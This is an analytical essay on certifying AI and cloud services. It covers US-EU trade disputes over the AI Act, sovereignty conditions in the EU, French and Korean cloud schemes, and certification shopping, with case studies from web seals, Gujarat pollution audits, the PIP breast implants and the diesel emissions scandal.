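The United States at first objected to the AI Act through ordinary trade diplomacy. It agreed with the EU on a joint roadmap that called for non-discrimination in conformity assessment, then raised the issue in its 2022 and 2023 annual reports on foreign trade barriers, according to Busch. In 2025 it turned to threats against European digital rules as a whole. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance criticised heavy regulation of AI and said the United States would not accept tighter control of its technology companies by foreign governments. Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum that raised the prospect of tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulation.

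The United States and the European Union reached a partial settlement on 21 August 2025. In a joint statement, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without settling which digital rules were unjustified, and said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, and the European Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

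Most of this pressure concerned digital taxes, online content and competition law. AI certification was a smaller part, so the threats are weak evidence of what Washington would give up to change the AI Act's procedures. The EU kept those procedures when it amended the Act in July 2026, but postponed the high-risk rules. It presented the changes as simplification for its own companies, many of which had asked for relief, so the effect of American pressure is hard to isolate.

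The argument that AI conformity assessment is a trade barrier is older than the Act. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, made it in its *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission's White Paper* (2020). It predicted that the procedure would discourage some foreign firms from entering the EU and reduce the sales of those that did. Developers would need to satisfy European standards and, where the law required an outside assessment, hire a certifier located in the EU. ITIF pointed out that the EU itself criticises other countries for such location rules. It also feared that there would be too few certifiers, that developers would be asked for source code, and that other countries would copy the European system and later hurt European exporters.

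Defenders of the Act reply that its rules bind European and foreign firms alike. This is a good answer to the charge of legal discrimination, and ITIF itself accepted that the EU may regulate if its rules are proportionate and non-discriminatory. It is a weaker answer on economic effects, because India's quality control orders also bind everyone, and imports of intermediate goods still fell after the orders took effect.

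The final Act also addresses some of ITIF's objections. Most stand-alone high-risk systems do not need a European certifier. Authorities may demand source code only when they need it and other ways of checking have failed or proved insufficient. ITIF had objected to a suggestion by Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, that the EU might force foreign developers to retrain their systems in Europe on European data. The Act instead requires data that suit the place where the system will be used, regardless of where the developer trains it.

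ITIF's objection to the location rule still holds for biometric systems that need outside assessment, and an agreement under Article 39 of the Act could resolve it without weakening any requirement. ITIF's broader claim that the rules are unnecessary because the market would stop flawed systems before they spread is much less convincing for hiring tools. Employers choose and pay for these tools, while the applicants who are wrongly rejected are not the vendor's customers and usually never learn why they were rejected.

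## Ownership and location conditions in cloud and AI certification

Some certification conditions apply to the supplier instead of the product. They concern who owns the supplier, where it keeps data, or which government can give it orders. A cloud provider with strong security can therefore be refused a certificate because an American company owns it. The EU, France and South Korea have all tried such conditions for cloud services, which let customers rent computers over the internet. The conditions matter for AI because large models usually run in the cloud. They also affect most of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 65 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure market in 2024, and European providers had 15 per cent, according to *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025), a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies.

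### Why governments ask who owns a cloud provider

The best security argument for considering a cloud provider's ownership as well as its server location is that a foreign government could harm customers by ordering the provider to hand over their data or stop the service. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even from servers abroad. A German hospital that moves its records from Virginia to Frankfurt therefore gains little protection from American orders if an American company runs the Frankfurt servers.

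Encryption solves part of the problem. If the hospital encrypts its records and keeps the keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. But an AI service usually has to read data to process it, and encryption doesn't keep a service running. The fear of losing a service grew in May 2025, when Microsoft was suspected of suspending the email of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. Microsoft's president denied that the company had cut services to the court. In June 2026, the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model gave European policymakers another example of that risk, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

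The industrial argument is that domestic providers need customers. European providers' share of the EU market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). New providers have to invest heavily before they earn anything, and large providers have lower costs. A government that reserves contracts for domestic providers gives them business they would otherwise struggle to win, even if no foreign government ever issues an order. Because both arguments support the same condition, it may not be possible to tell the motive from the wording alone.

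An ownership condition can also make customers less secure. Bômont notes that Baltic and eastern European states, which Russian hackers regularly attack, want the most advanced protection available and often buy it from American firms. The risk of hacking is hard to compare with the risk of secret orders for data, because a customer can count attempted break-ins but may never learn of such an order.

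### The EU cloud scheme and its four drafts

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began drafting a common certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS) under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The first draft covered matters such as malware protection, encryption and backup capacity, at three levels of assurance. On location and jurisdiction, it only required providers to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied. After a public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA to add a condition at the highest assurance level that would keep data beyond the reach of non-European law. Debate since then has mostly been about this "sovereignty requirement".

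| Draft | Condition on ownership or location |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The provider discloses where data are and which laws apply |
| May 2023 | At the highest level, data stay in the EU and the provider has its global headquarters there |
| Late 2023 | The data location rule applies only at a new "high+" level |
| March 2024 | No sovereignty requirement; the provider discloses where data are |

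The leaked May 2023 draft required that only companies based in the EU operate the service, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Oceans Apart* (2023). The law firm Skadden's *Latest Draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme* (2023) reports that a draft later that year limited this requirement to the top certification level, "high+". Certification was always to be voluntary, but the EU's NIS2 directive lets member states require important organisations to use certified services. An American provider that could not reach the top level might therefore have lost hospitals, power companies and ministries as customers.

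In July 2022 Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed a joint paper against the requirement, and by late 2023 the Netherlands was leading a group of twelve. France, Italy and Spain supported it. Bômont also lists Germany as a supporter, but the Cross-Border Data Forum reported that it kept an "ambiguous silence" in 2023. According to Inside Privacy's *Implications of the EU Cybersecurity Scheme for Cloud Services*, Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands argued that a rule on where a company has its headquarters was political and did not belong in a cybersecurity certificate. *Building Resilience*, Bauer's paper for the think tank ECIPE, warned that other countries would copy the rule. Industry supporters replied in a statement, Global Security Mag's *EUCS ensuring full transparency and protection for European cloud users*, that without the rule a provider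 exposed to foreign access orders could get the highest certificate.

Both camps also had commercial interests, so the dispute was not simply between security and trade. The Netherlands and Poland had agreements with large American providers, and many French companies had spent heavily to meet a French scheme with a similar requirement.

ENISA dropped the sovereignty requirement from the draft EU cloud certification scheme (EUCS) in March 2024 and left the matter to national regulators. Reuters' *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme, document shows* (2024) reported that the change could make it easier for Amazon, Google and Microsoft to bid for contracts. But France halted adoption at a meeting in April 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score*. The Cybersecurity Act normally ends national schemes once an EU scheme on the same subject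 takes effect, as Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cyber certification scheme postponed once again* explains. France could have lost its strict national scheme to a weaker European one. The EU had still not adopted EUCS when the Commission published its cloud proposal in June 2026.

### The 2026 proposals

The Commission now wants to remove ownership from the technical certificate and deal with it separately. In January 2026 it proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that treats influence by a foreign government as a "non-technical risk". The Commission could designate a country, and the companies it controls, as high-risk suppliers, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026). Certifiers could no longer certify those suppliers' products, as TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk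 suppliers* reports. A listed Chinese company would be ineligible even if its equipment passed every test. China objected to the proposal at the WTO.

The proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act followed on 3 June 2026. It describes certification under the Cybersecurity Act as "not suited" to sovereignty concerns, largely as the Dutch and their allies had argued. Work on EUCS is to resume as a technical scheme, and the sovereignty conditions return in a separate system of four "Union assurance levels". The table draws on the proposal, its annexes and, for level 4, Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

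| Level | Who assesses the provider | Treatment of a foreign-controlled provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Eligible if it has an establishment, servers and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | An independent auditor | Eligible if it can prevent foreign access to data and foreign interruption of the service |
| 3 | An independent auditor | Ineligible unless the Commission has approved its home country |
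| 4 | An independent auditor | Ineligible; the provider must also control all the software |

For levels 2 to 4, a national authority reviews the audit and other member states can object. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set conditions that go well beyond ownership. Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Chinese providers would probably struggle to show this because China requires early reporting of such flaws. From level 2, providers may not let foreign companies train AI on data that the service generates, and support staff must work in the EU. At level 3, the staff must also be EU citizens.

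Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. Where a government finds that an activity helps to preserve public order, the body responsible would have to buy level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the risk. The proposal reserves the highest level for the most critical activities, such as defence. It allows exceptions if no suitable service exists or the cost would be disproportionate. Levels 1 and 2 are open to American-owned providers, so they could still compete for much of the public market unless governments assign many services to the upper levels.

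The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has drawn opposing criticisms. Those who call it discriminatory are mostly non-European companies and groups, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with a University of Amsterdam legal scholar, finds it more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. Both criticisms can be right, because the upper levels exclude most foreign-owned firms while the lower levels leave the market much as it is.

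The Commission's proposal explicitly lists a larger market share for European providers by 2035 among its objectives, along with the protection of public order. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, public buyers would also have to consider how far a bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI industry, for example by using hardware designed or made in the EU. These criteria may not decide the award. The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in November 2026, when members of the European Parliament again linked control over essential technology with growth for Europe's own industry, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

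Ownership and location conditions do not change the CE mark, since the AI Act does not cover sovereignty. A supplier of a hiring tool could carry out its conformity assessment correctly and still lose a ministry as a customer because the tool runs on a cloud service that lacks the required sovereignty level.

### France and South Korea

France already has the strict rule that the EU could not agree on. The French cybersecurity agency runs a certification scheme called SecNumCloud. Version 3.2, from March 2022, requires providers to keep customer and technical data in the EU and to use support staff based there. It also limits each non-EU shareholder to a stake of less than 25 per cent, according to ITIF (2025), which calls the scheme one of Europe's most protectionist digital rules. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Trusted Cloud* that the scheme has become the cornerstone of the French government's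 "trusted cloud" policy.

These conditions remain despite American objections, but American companies have found a way around them. Google formed a venture with the French defence company Thales, and Microsoft worked with Capgemini and Orange, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EU relaxes cloud contract bidding rules for hyperscalers*. In these arrangements, a French company controls the service, but the underlying technology remains largely American. Bômont reports that such "sovereign" services give real technical protection but cannot rule out foreign interference, and that they take customers whom European providers hoped to win. The ownership rule has thus helped some French firms, such as Thales, more than it has helped independent French cloud companies. Level 4 of the EU proposal would probably exclude these ventures, because they do not control the software's development.

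South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) relies more on location. Providers needed its certificate to sell to public bodies. In January 2023 the government split it into high, middle and low tiers, partly to let foreign providers compete for less sensitive work. But even the low tier required operating staff, data and backups to be in Korea, according to ITIF's *South Korea's Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the scheme a technical barrier to trade because American providers would have to build a separate version of their service for Korea. Microsoft, Google and Amazon nevertheless obtained low-tier certificates between late 2024 and spring 2025.

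Lee's *Cloud Security Certification Relaxation Benefits Only Overseas Operators* reports that Korean critics at a parliamentary forum in 2022 warned the reform would help only foreign companies and could give them sensitive public data. Domestic providers stood to gain from that argument, but France raises the same concern about data. European companies took the American side, and in 2025 their chamber of commerce in Seoul asked Korea to open more contracts to foreign providers, according to MLex's *South Korea urged to ease cloud security rules to allow foreign providers* (2025).

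American pressure continued in 2026. In March the US Trade Representative complained in its annual report that Korea had limited a May 2025 tender for AI chips and cloud services to Korean companies, according to Asia Economy's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. A Korean official told the same outlet that the restriction was due to special circumstances. In April the government announced that it would abolish CSAP for public-sector use and move all checks to a single framework under the National Intelligence Service. Yulchon's *Unification of Public Cloud Security Policy in Korea* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives simpler oversight as the reason and does not mention the United States. Providers previously had to pass a separate security review as well as CSAP, so the change should save them some duplication. It will help foreign providers much less if the new framework keeps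 the location conditions. BSA (2026), an American software lobby, had warned in February that a nominally voluntary CSAP could leave the same barriers in place.

Geist (2026), in *The Global Battle for Data Control*, points out that the United States claims legal access to data its companies hold abroad, yet uses trade policy against countries that try to put their data out of its reach. The trade policy would be easier to defend without the claim to access, because that claim, made under the CLOUD Act, is much of the security argument for ownership conditions.

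### Who writes the AI standards

Governments can also restrict who writes the requirements. National bodies vote on standards in CEN and CENELEC. ETSI, a third European standards organisation, specialises in telecommunications. Its direct members include companies, among them European subsidiaries of foreign groups, and large companies have more votes than small ones. The Commission complained in 2022 that this system gave some multinationals too much power over standards that support EU law.

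Under Regulation 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request for standards, which projects to start in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. Companies can still propose text and argue for it. In May 2023 the Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC but not to ETSI, although ETSI had worked on AI security for several years. ETSI's voting system is a likely reason, but the Commission may also have chosen CEN and CENELEC because they had already set up a joint committee on AI.

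This change did not remove foreign companies from the work. Experts join the AI committee through national bodies, and an American company with an office in Germany or Ireland can nominate its employees there. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Nearly a quarter of those corporate members, or about 13 per cent of the whole committee, worked for American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

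Seat counts probably understate these companies' influence, because some committee members draft much more of the text than others. An engineer whose employer pays for full-time standards work can write many more pages than an academic who joins in the evenings, and the national bodies then vote on the resulting text. But neither the seat counts nor Gornet's general finding that large multinationals are over-represented shows which clauses of the AI standards a company weakened. To establish that, researchers would need to compare successive drafts with each company's proposals.

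Developers could capture the committee by favouring requirements they already meet, such as keeping a written risk procedure, over limits on error rates that their products might fail. European companies have the same incentive, so a developer's nationality is a poor reason to trust or suspect its proposals. Excluding American developers could also deprive the committee of knowledge it needs, because many of the people who have tested the most capable models work for them. Without those experts, the committee could write a test that nobody can run or that every system passes. Letting them help with the drafting while national bodies hold the votes is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if the national bodies include enough independent experts to notice a weak clause.

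### Would a domestic supplier fail too?

Identifying what could go wrong for the customer, and then asking whether a domestic supplier with the same weakness would also fail certification, helps to separate the security motive from the industrial one.

| Condition | Would a domestic supplier with the same weakness fail? |
|---|---|
| Protection against malware (EUCS) | Yes |
| Staff and data inside the country (South Korea) | Yes, if its own staff or data are abroad |
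| Separation from subsidiaries outside the EU (level 2) | Yes |
| No foreign control (level 3) | Not always, because it can remedy some of its exposure to foreign law |
| Home country opens its cloud market to EU providers (level 3 approval) | No; the condition does not concern a weakness in the service |

The level 2 rule on subsidiaries is good evidence of a real security aim, because it burdens European companies. A French provider with an office in New York is also exposed to American orders, and the proposal requires it to separate that office from the parent company. At level 3, an American-owned provider in Paris can't qualify by making a similar separation. The difference has a security reason, since a parent company can usually give orders to its subsidiary but not the reverse. Whether that reason justifies the difference depends on how well an auditor can verify that a foreign parent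 has given up control.

The last row is a trade condition. To qualify for level 3 approval, a foreign country must have acceptable laws on data access and service interruption, but it must also keep its cloud market open to EU providers and give them equal access to public contracts. A Korean provider could therefore be ineligible because Korea favours its own firms, even if Korean law posed no danger to European data. The trade condition does not make that data safer, though the EU may have good reasons to bargain for access to Korean contracts.

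The test can miss some industrial motives. Korea's location rule applies equally to all providers, but a Korean provider already has its staff in Korea and a foreign one has to hire them. The test also depends on naming a real weakness. Under the proposed European tender criteria, a German bidder that uses American chips would score lower, just as an American bidder would. But a chip's origin matters to security only if the buyer can say what might go wrong with the chip. The weakness is easier to name when a hiring tool makes biased errors, because the tool rejects the same qualified applicants whoever owns it.

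## Certification shopping: how companies choose among certifiers

A company that needs a certificate can usually choose who examines its product. Certification shopping means choosing the certifier or authority most likely to approve. It does most harm when four conditions hold together. The applicant pays, so a certifier that refuses may lose a customer. Several certifiers compete, so the applicant can go elsewhere. Refusals stay private, so the next certifier doesn't know about them. And one approval opens every market, so a single lenient certifier is enough. The EU's single market meets the last condition by design, because a kettle or car approved in one member state may be sold in all of them.

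### What repeated attempts do to a certificate

Suppose half of all AI systems of some type are unsafe. Each certifier approves a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. The table shows what happens to 1,000 systems, 500 safe and 500 unsafe, if applicants may take a rejected system to another certifier.

| Certifiers an applicant may try | Safe systems certified | Unsafe systems certified | Unsafe share of certified systems |
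|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 2 | 495 | 180 | 27% |
| 3 | about 500 | 244 | 33% |

An unsafe system fails all three examinations with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so it is certified with probability 0.488. The unsafe share of certified systems rises from about 18 to about 33 per cent, although no certifier has lowered its standards. Second and third attempts gain certificates for 50 safe systems that the first certifier wrongly refused, but also for 144 unsafe ones.

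The calculation assumes that the certifiers' mistakes are independent, so that failing once does not change a system's chance of passing the next examination. If all the certifiers run the same test and miss the same faults, a system that fails once will fail every time, and the share stays at 18 per cent. Real certifiers probably fall between these two cases. Shopping therefore works best where examiners rely on judgement and disagree with each other, which is more common with AI than with simple products such as kettles.

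Applicants may also know in advance which certifier is lenient. Suppose two certifiers each pass 5 per cent of unsafe systems and a third passes 50 per cent, so the average is still 20 per cent. If every applicant goes straight to the third and applies only once, about 36 per cent of certified systems are unsafe. Counting repeat applications would not detect this kind of shopping.

Earlier refusals are useful to the next certifier. In the original example, a system that one certifier has refused has an 89 per cent chance (0.4/0.45) of being unsafe, and after two refusals the chance is over 98 per cent. A second certifier that knew about the first refusal would examine the system much harder. Retrying does no harm if the company has fixed the fault in the meantime, so the next certifier needs to know what has changed as well as who refused.

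### Web seals that attracted the wrong sites

In the 2000s, companies such as TRUSTe sold websites a seal to display on registration and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy, using SiteAdvisor's safety ratings for about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it.

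The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail in more ways. He attributed the gap to TRUSTe's weak checks and to its fee, which it earned only if it certified the site. Careless sites had the most to gain from a seal that was easy to get. The problem seems to have grown. None of the sites certified in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of those on the January 2006 list, although Edelman had to judge the earlier sites by their later behaviour.

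TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also objected, fairly, that the study measured spyware and the volume of email, which its privacy rules did not cover, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But TRUSTe's enforcement record was poor. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

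Edelman's study measures which sites seek a lenient seal, but it does not measure shopping because he did not follow refused sites from one certifier to another. His nearest evidence is a comparison with BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants more thoroughly. Of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in his sample, 3 were untrustworthy, about 1 per cent, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants. The laxer certifier kept the larger share of the market, although BBBOnLine's slowness may have driven sites away as much as its strictness did.

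### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence that these incentives can be changed comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 heavily polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report.

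Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. The researchers assigned each of the other plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of these auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' also earned more.

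Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news report on the experiment, states that about 59 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but standard audits caught only 7 per cent. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 for a typical textile mill, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

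The new arrangement cut false passes by 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 6. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 with the most extreme readings capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit did not clearly rise.

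The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other, because a higher fee without re-checks could become a kickback to the plant, and re-checks do less if a plant can still dismiss a strict auditor. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator any say in who audits whom, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial.

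An AI regulator could copy Gujarat's assignment and payment rules more easily than its accuracy bonus. A second team can check a pollution reading a fortnight later, but an assessor's opinion on whether a hiring tool has adequate human oversight isn't a number that can be checked this way.

### Breast implants and the limits of a paper check

More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) before the product left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. PIP had filled implants with industrial-grade silicone. The implants carried the CE mark, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was the notified body. TÜV maintained that its job was to check only the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast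 implant scare* (2015).

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable over PIP's breast implants. A commercial court held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body, such as TÜV, has no general duty to inspect devices but must take all necessary steps once it has signs that a device may not comply (Wery, *Dispositif médical non conforme*, 2017). In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found such a sign in PIP's accounts. It ruled that TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and ordered compensation for more than 13,000 women (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). Three months later the Paris appeal court rejected the claims of many other women (TÜV Rheinland, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, 2021). The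 conflicting judgments went to France's highest civil court, which issued four decisions in May 2023.

The PIP case is weak evidence of certification shopping, though it is often cited as a case of a captured certifier. The litigation was about how TÜV did its checks, not whether PIP had picked it for leniency. The case does show how little a certificate may cover when the certifier examines only a company's procedures. A stricter certifier that also looked only at procedures might have approved PIP too. Notified bodies under the AI Act could make a similar mistake with biometric systems unless they also test the software.

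Liability gives certifiers a reason to inspect more carefully, and Edelman recommended it for the worst errors by issuers of web seals. In PIP's case, courts were still issuing conflicting rulings on the certifier's liability more than a decade after the implants left the market, too late to have much influence on the people who had inspected the factory.

### Diesel cars and 28 approval authorities

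Car approval in the EU met all four conditions for certification shopping. A carmaker could apply to the type-approval authority of any member state, and one approval was valid in all of them. Testing bodies called technical services carried out or supervised the tests, often in the carmaker's own laboratory. The carmaker usually chose and paid the technical service.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. The company admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide contained a "defeat device", as the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) recounts. The software detected the laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

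The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), based on a year-long investigation by its members, describes a system open to shopping at almost every step. Authorities interpreted the common rules differently, and carmakers were in principle free to pick the most flexible authority with the lowest fees. Authorities had to report refusals but almost never refused anyone, because a carmaker that expected a refusal would stop the process first, and nothing effective prevented it from starting again in another country. Some technical services also sold carmakers advice on how to pass, and some were partly owned by carmakers. Running extra tests on their own initiative would have cost these services money and might have driven customers away.

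The inquiry found stronger evidence that manufacturers could shop for a lenient authority than that they did. Witnesses said manufacturers also chose authorities for their location, speed, language and technical specialisation. These are legitimate reasons, and they may well explain choices such as Tesla's to seek approval for its driver-assistance system through the Dutch authority. The approval authorities denied that fees compromised them, and the European Commission told the inquiry that it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest.

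Shopping also doesn't explain why nobody in Europe caught Volkswagen. Every authority relied on the same laboratory test, and Volkswagen designed its defeat device to pass it, so even the strictest authority in the EU would probably have approved the cars. In the terms of the earlier example, the examiners' errors were almost perfectly correlated. A common test gives companies less to gain from shopping, but a company that learns to beat the test can get past every certifier that uses it.

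### Why national industry makes shopping worse

A country that hosts a lenient certifier gets all the benefit but bears little of the harm. If a country with 1 per cent of the EU's car buyers approves a dirty model that sells evenly across the EU, it collects the whole fee and keeps the testing jobs, while about 99 per cent of the exhaust is emitted in other countries. Each government therefore has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its neighbours. The inquiry concluded that differing interpretations could lead authorities to compete.

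Countries with a large car industry don't need to attract foreign applicants, but they do have factories to protect. Under the old rules, only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval, so a national champion's own government often decided whether to punish it. By March 2017, when the inquiry published its report, no member state had withdrawn an approval or fined a manufacturer over the affair. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, then the European commissioner responsible for industry, told the European Parliament (2018) that the approval authorities had taken their enforcement duties "very lightly".

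Governments also weakened the test itself. The Commission had known since at least 2005 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and it began work on a road test in 2011. Minutes that the inquiry obtained show that Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary prevented the majority needed for a first vote. The legal limit was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the Commission first proposed allowing 128 in the road test for a transitional period. Eleven governments opposed this, and the governments settled on 168. According to the inquiry, some of them took a different position in public. The measuring equipment's margin of error justified some allowance, but the inquiry found no technical reason for one this large, since some cars already on sale met the 80-milligram limit on the road.

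The Greens/EFA's *New rules will ensure greater transparency in car industry*, a party statement, accused Germany in particular of resisting reform to defend its carmakers. The party had a political interest in saying so, and the minutes show that resistance extended well beyond Germany. They do not show each government's motive, but the most likely one is protecting jobs after the 2008 financial crisis. The inquiry blamed part of the delay on industry pressure to avoid new burdens in those years.

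### The reform of car approval

The EU replaced the approval law in 2018. The Commission can now review the work of national authorities, test cars itself, and suspend or withdraw approvals, so a home government's decision is no longer final. It can also fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to a European Parliament summary of the law. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, officials from the Commission and at least two other member states take part in assessing a technical service, and technical services gained the right and the duty to inspect factories unannounced. Member states must test cars already on the road, and independent groups may test them too.

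These changes deal with most of what the inquiry found, but carmakers can still choose which authority approves their cars and still pay for the tests. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2019 that the road test had already cut nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars significantly. It warned that carmakers might tune cars to the new test as they had done with the old one, that checks on the road would depend on how seriously each country took them, and that few independent groups could afford to run tests. The drop in emissions suggests that a better test did more, and faster, than any change in supervision.

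### What competition among certifiers is good for

Competition among certifiers has benefits, and a single certifier can also do harm. In the worked example, a single certifier whose decisions could not be appealed would keep out 50 of every 500 safe systems. If one of those systems detected cancer better than the one hospitals now use, the mistake would harm patients. Monopolies are also slow. India's standards bureau, the only option for its applicants, commonly takes seven or eight months to certify a foreign factory. When carmakers choose an authority for its speed, they put pressure on slower ones to improve. Specialised certifiers can also build knowledge that a general office lacks.

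The Gujarat trial shows where this argument fails. Competition there cut the price of an audit to well below the cost of doing it, because the plants were paying for a favourable report. Competition on price and speed helps the public only if someone checks that the cheaper and faster certifier has done the same work. Restricting choice also has a drawback that the trial could not measure, which is that an auditor assigned clients by lottery has less reason to be quick, polite or inventive. This would matter more for a new technology than for sampling waste water.

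Having too few AI certifiers may at first be a bigger problem than having too many. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 partly to bring more assessors into the system. A provider can't shop around if the only qualified body has a waiting list, but a government rushing to shorten that list may be tempted to designate weak certifiers.

### Which safeguards the AI Act contains

The providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, so the safeguards matter mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. The table covers the Act's own procedure, which applies to biometric systems.

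| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | In the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Strong, but only as part of the Gujarat package | No; the provider normally chooses its notified body |
| Pooled payment | The same | No; the provider pays the body directly |
| Shared record of refusals | Indirect; the diesel inquiry shows how makers avoid creating one | Yes, but with a gap for withdrawn applications |
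| Joint assessment of certifiers | Little so far | Partly; other states and the Commission may object to a designation |
| Re-testing after sale | Strong in Gujarat, and encouraging for diesel cars | Authorities have the power, but no minimum number of tests |

Random assignment and pooled payment would change the Act most. The Act removes the provider's choice of assessor only for certain public uses of biometric systems, such as policing, where a public authority does the assessment. The American system for cars shows that a weaker form of pooling is practical. Carmakers pay fees to the Environmental Protection Agency, which passes them to the Treasury, and Congress funds the agency separately. This protects the agency's independence, but Volkswagen's American cars also passed the laboratory test, so independent funding did not remove the need for road tests.

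The AI Act has a better system for recording refusals than the one carmakers avoided. Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell each other which approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, and an applicant must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body. But a provider that expects a refusal can withdraw its application first, as carmakers did, and then truthfully make that declaration when it applies elsewhere. The EU's medical device regulation closes this gap by requiring manufacturers to disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that a notified body refused. Adding that clause to the AI Act would add almost no burden.

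Joint assessment makes it harder for a government to designate a weak certifier to help its own industry. But under the AI Act, the national authority does the examination, and authorities in other member states may have as little as two weeks to review the file. The Commission can investigate a notified body later and, if the member state does not act, suspend or withdraw its designation. That power is useful in a scandal, but probably too severe to use against a body that is only slightly more lenient than its competitors.

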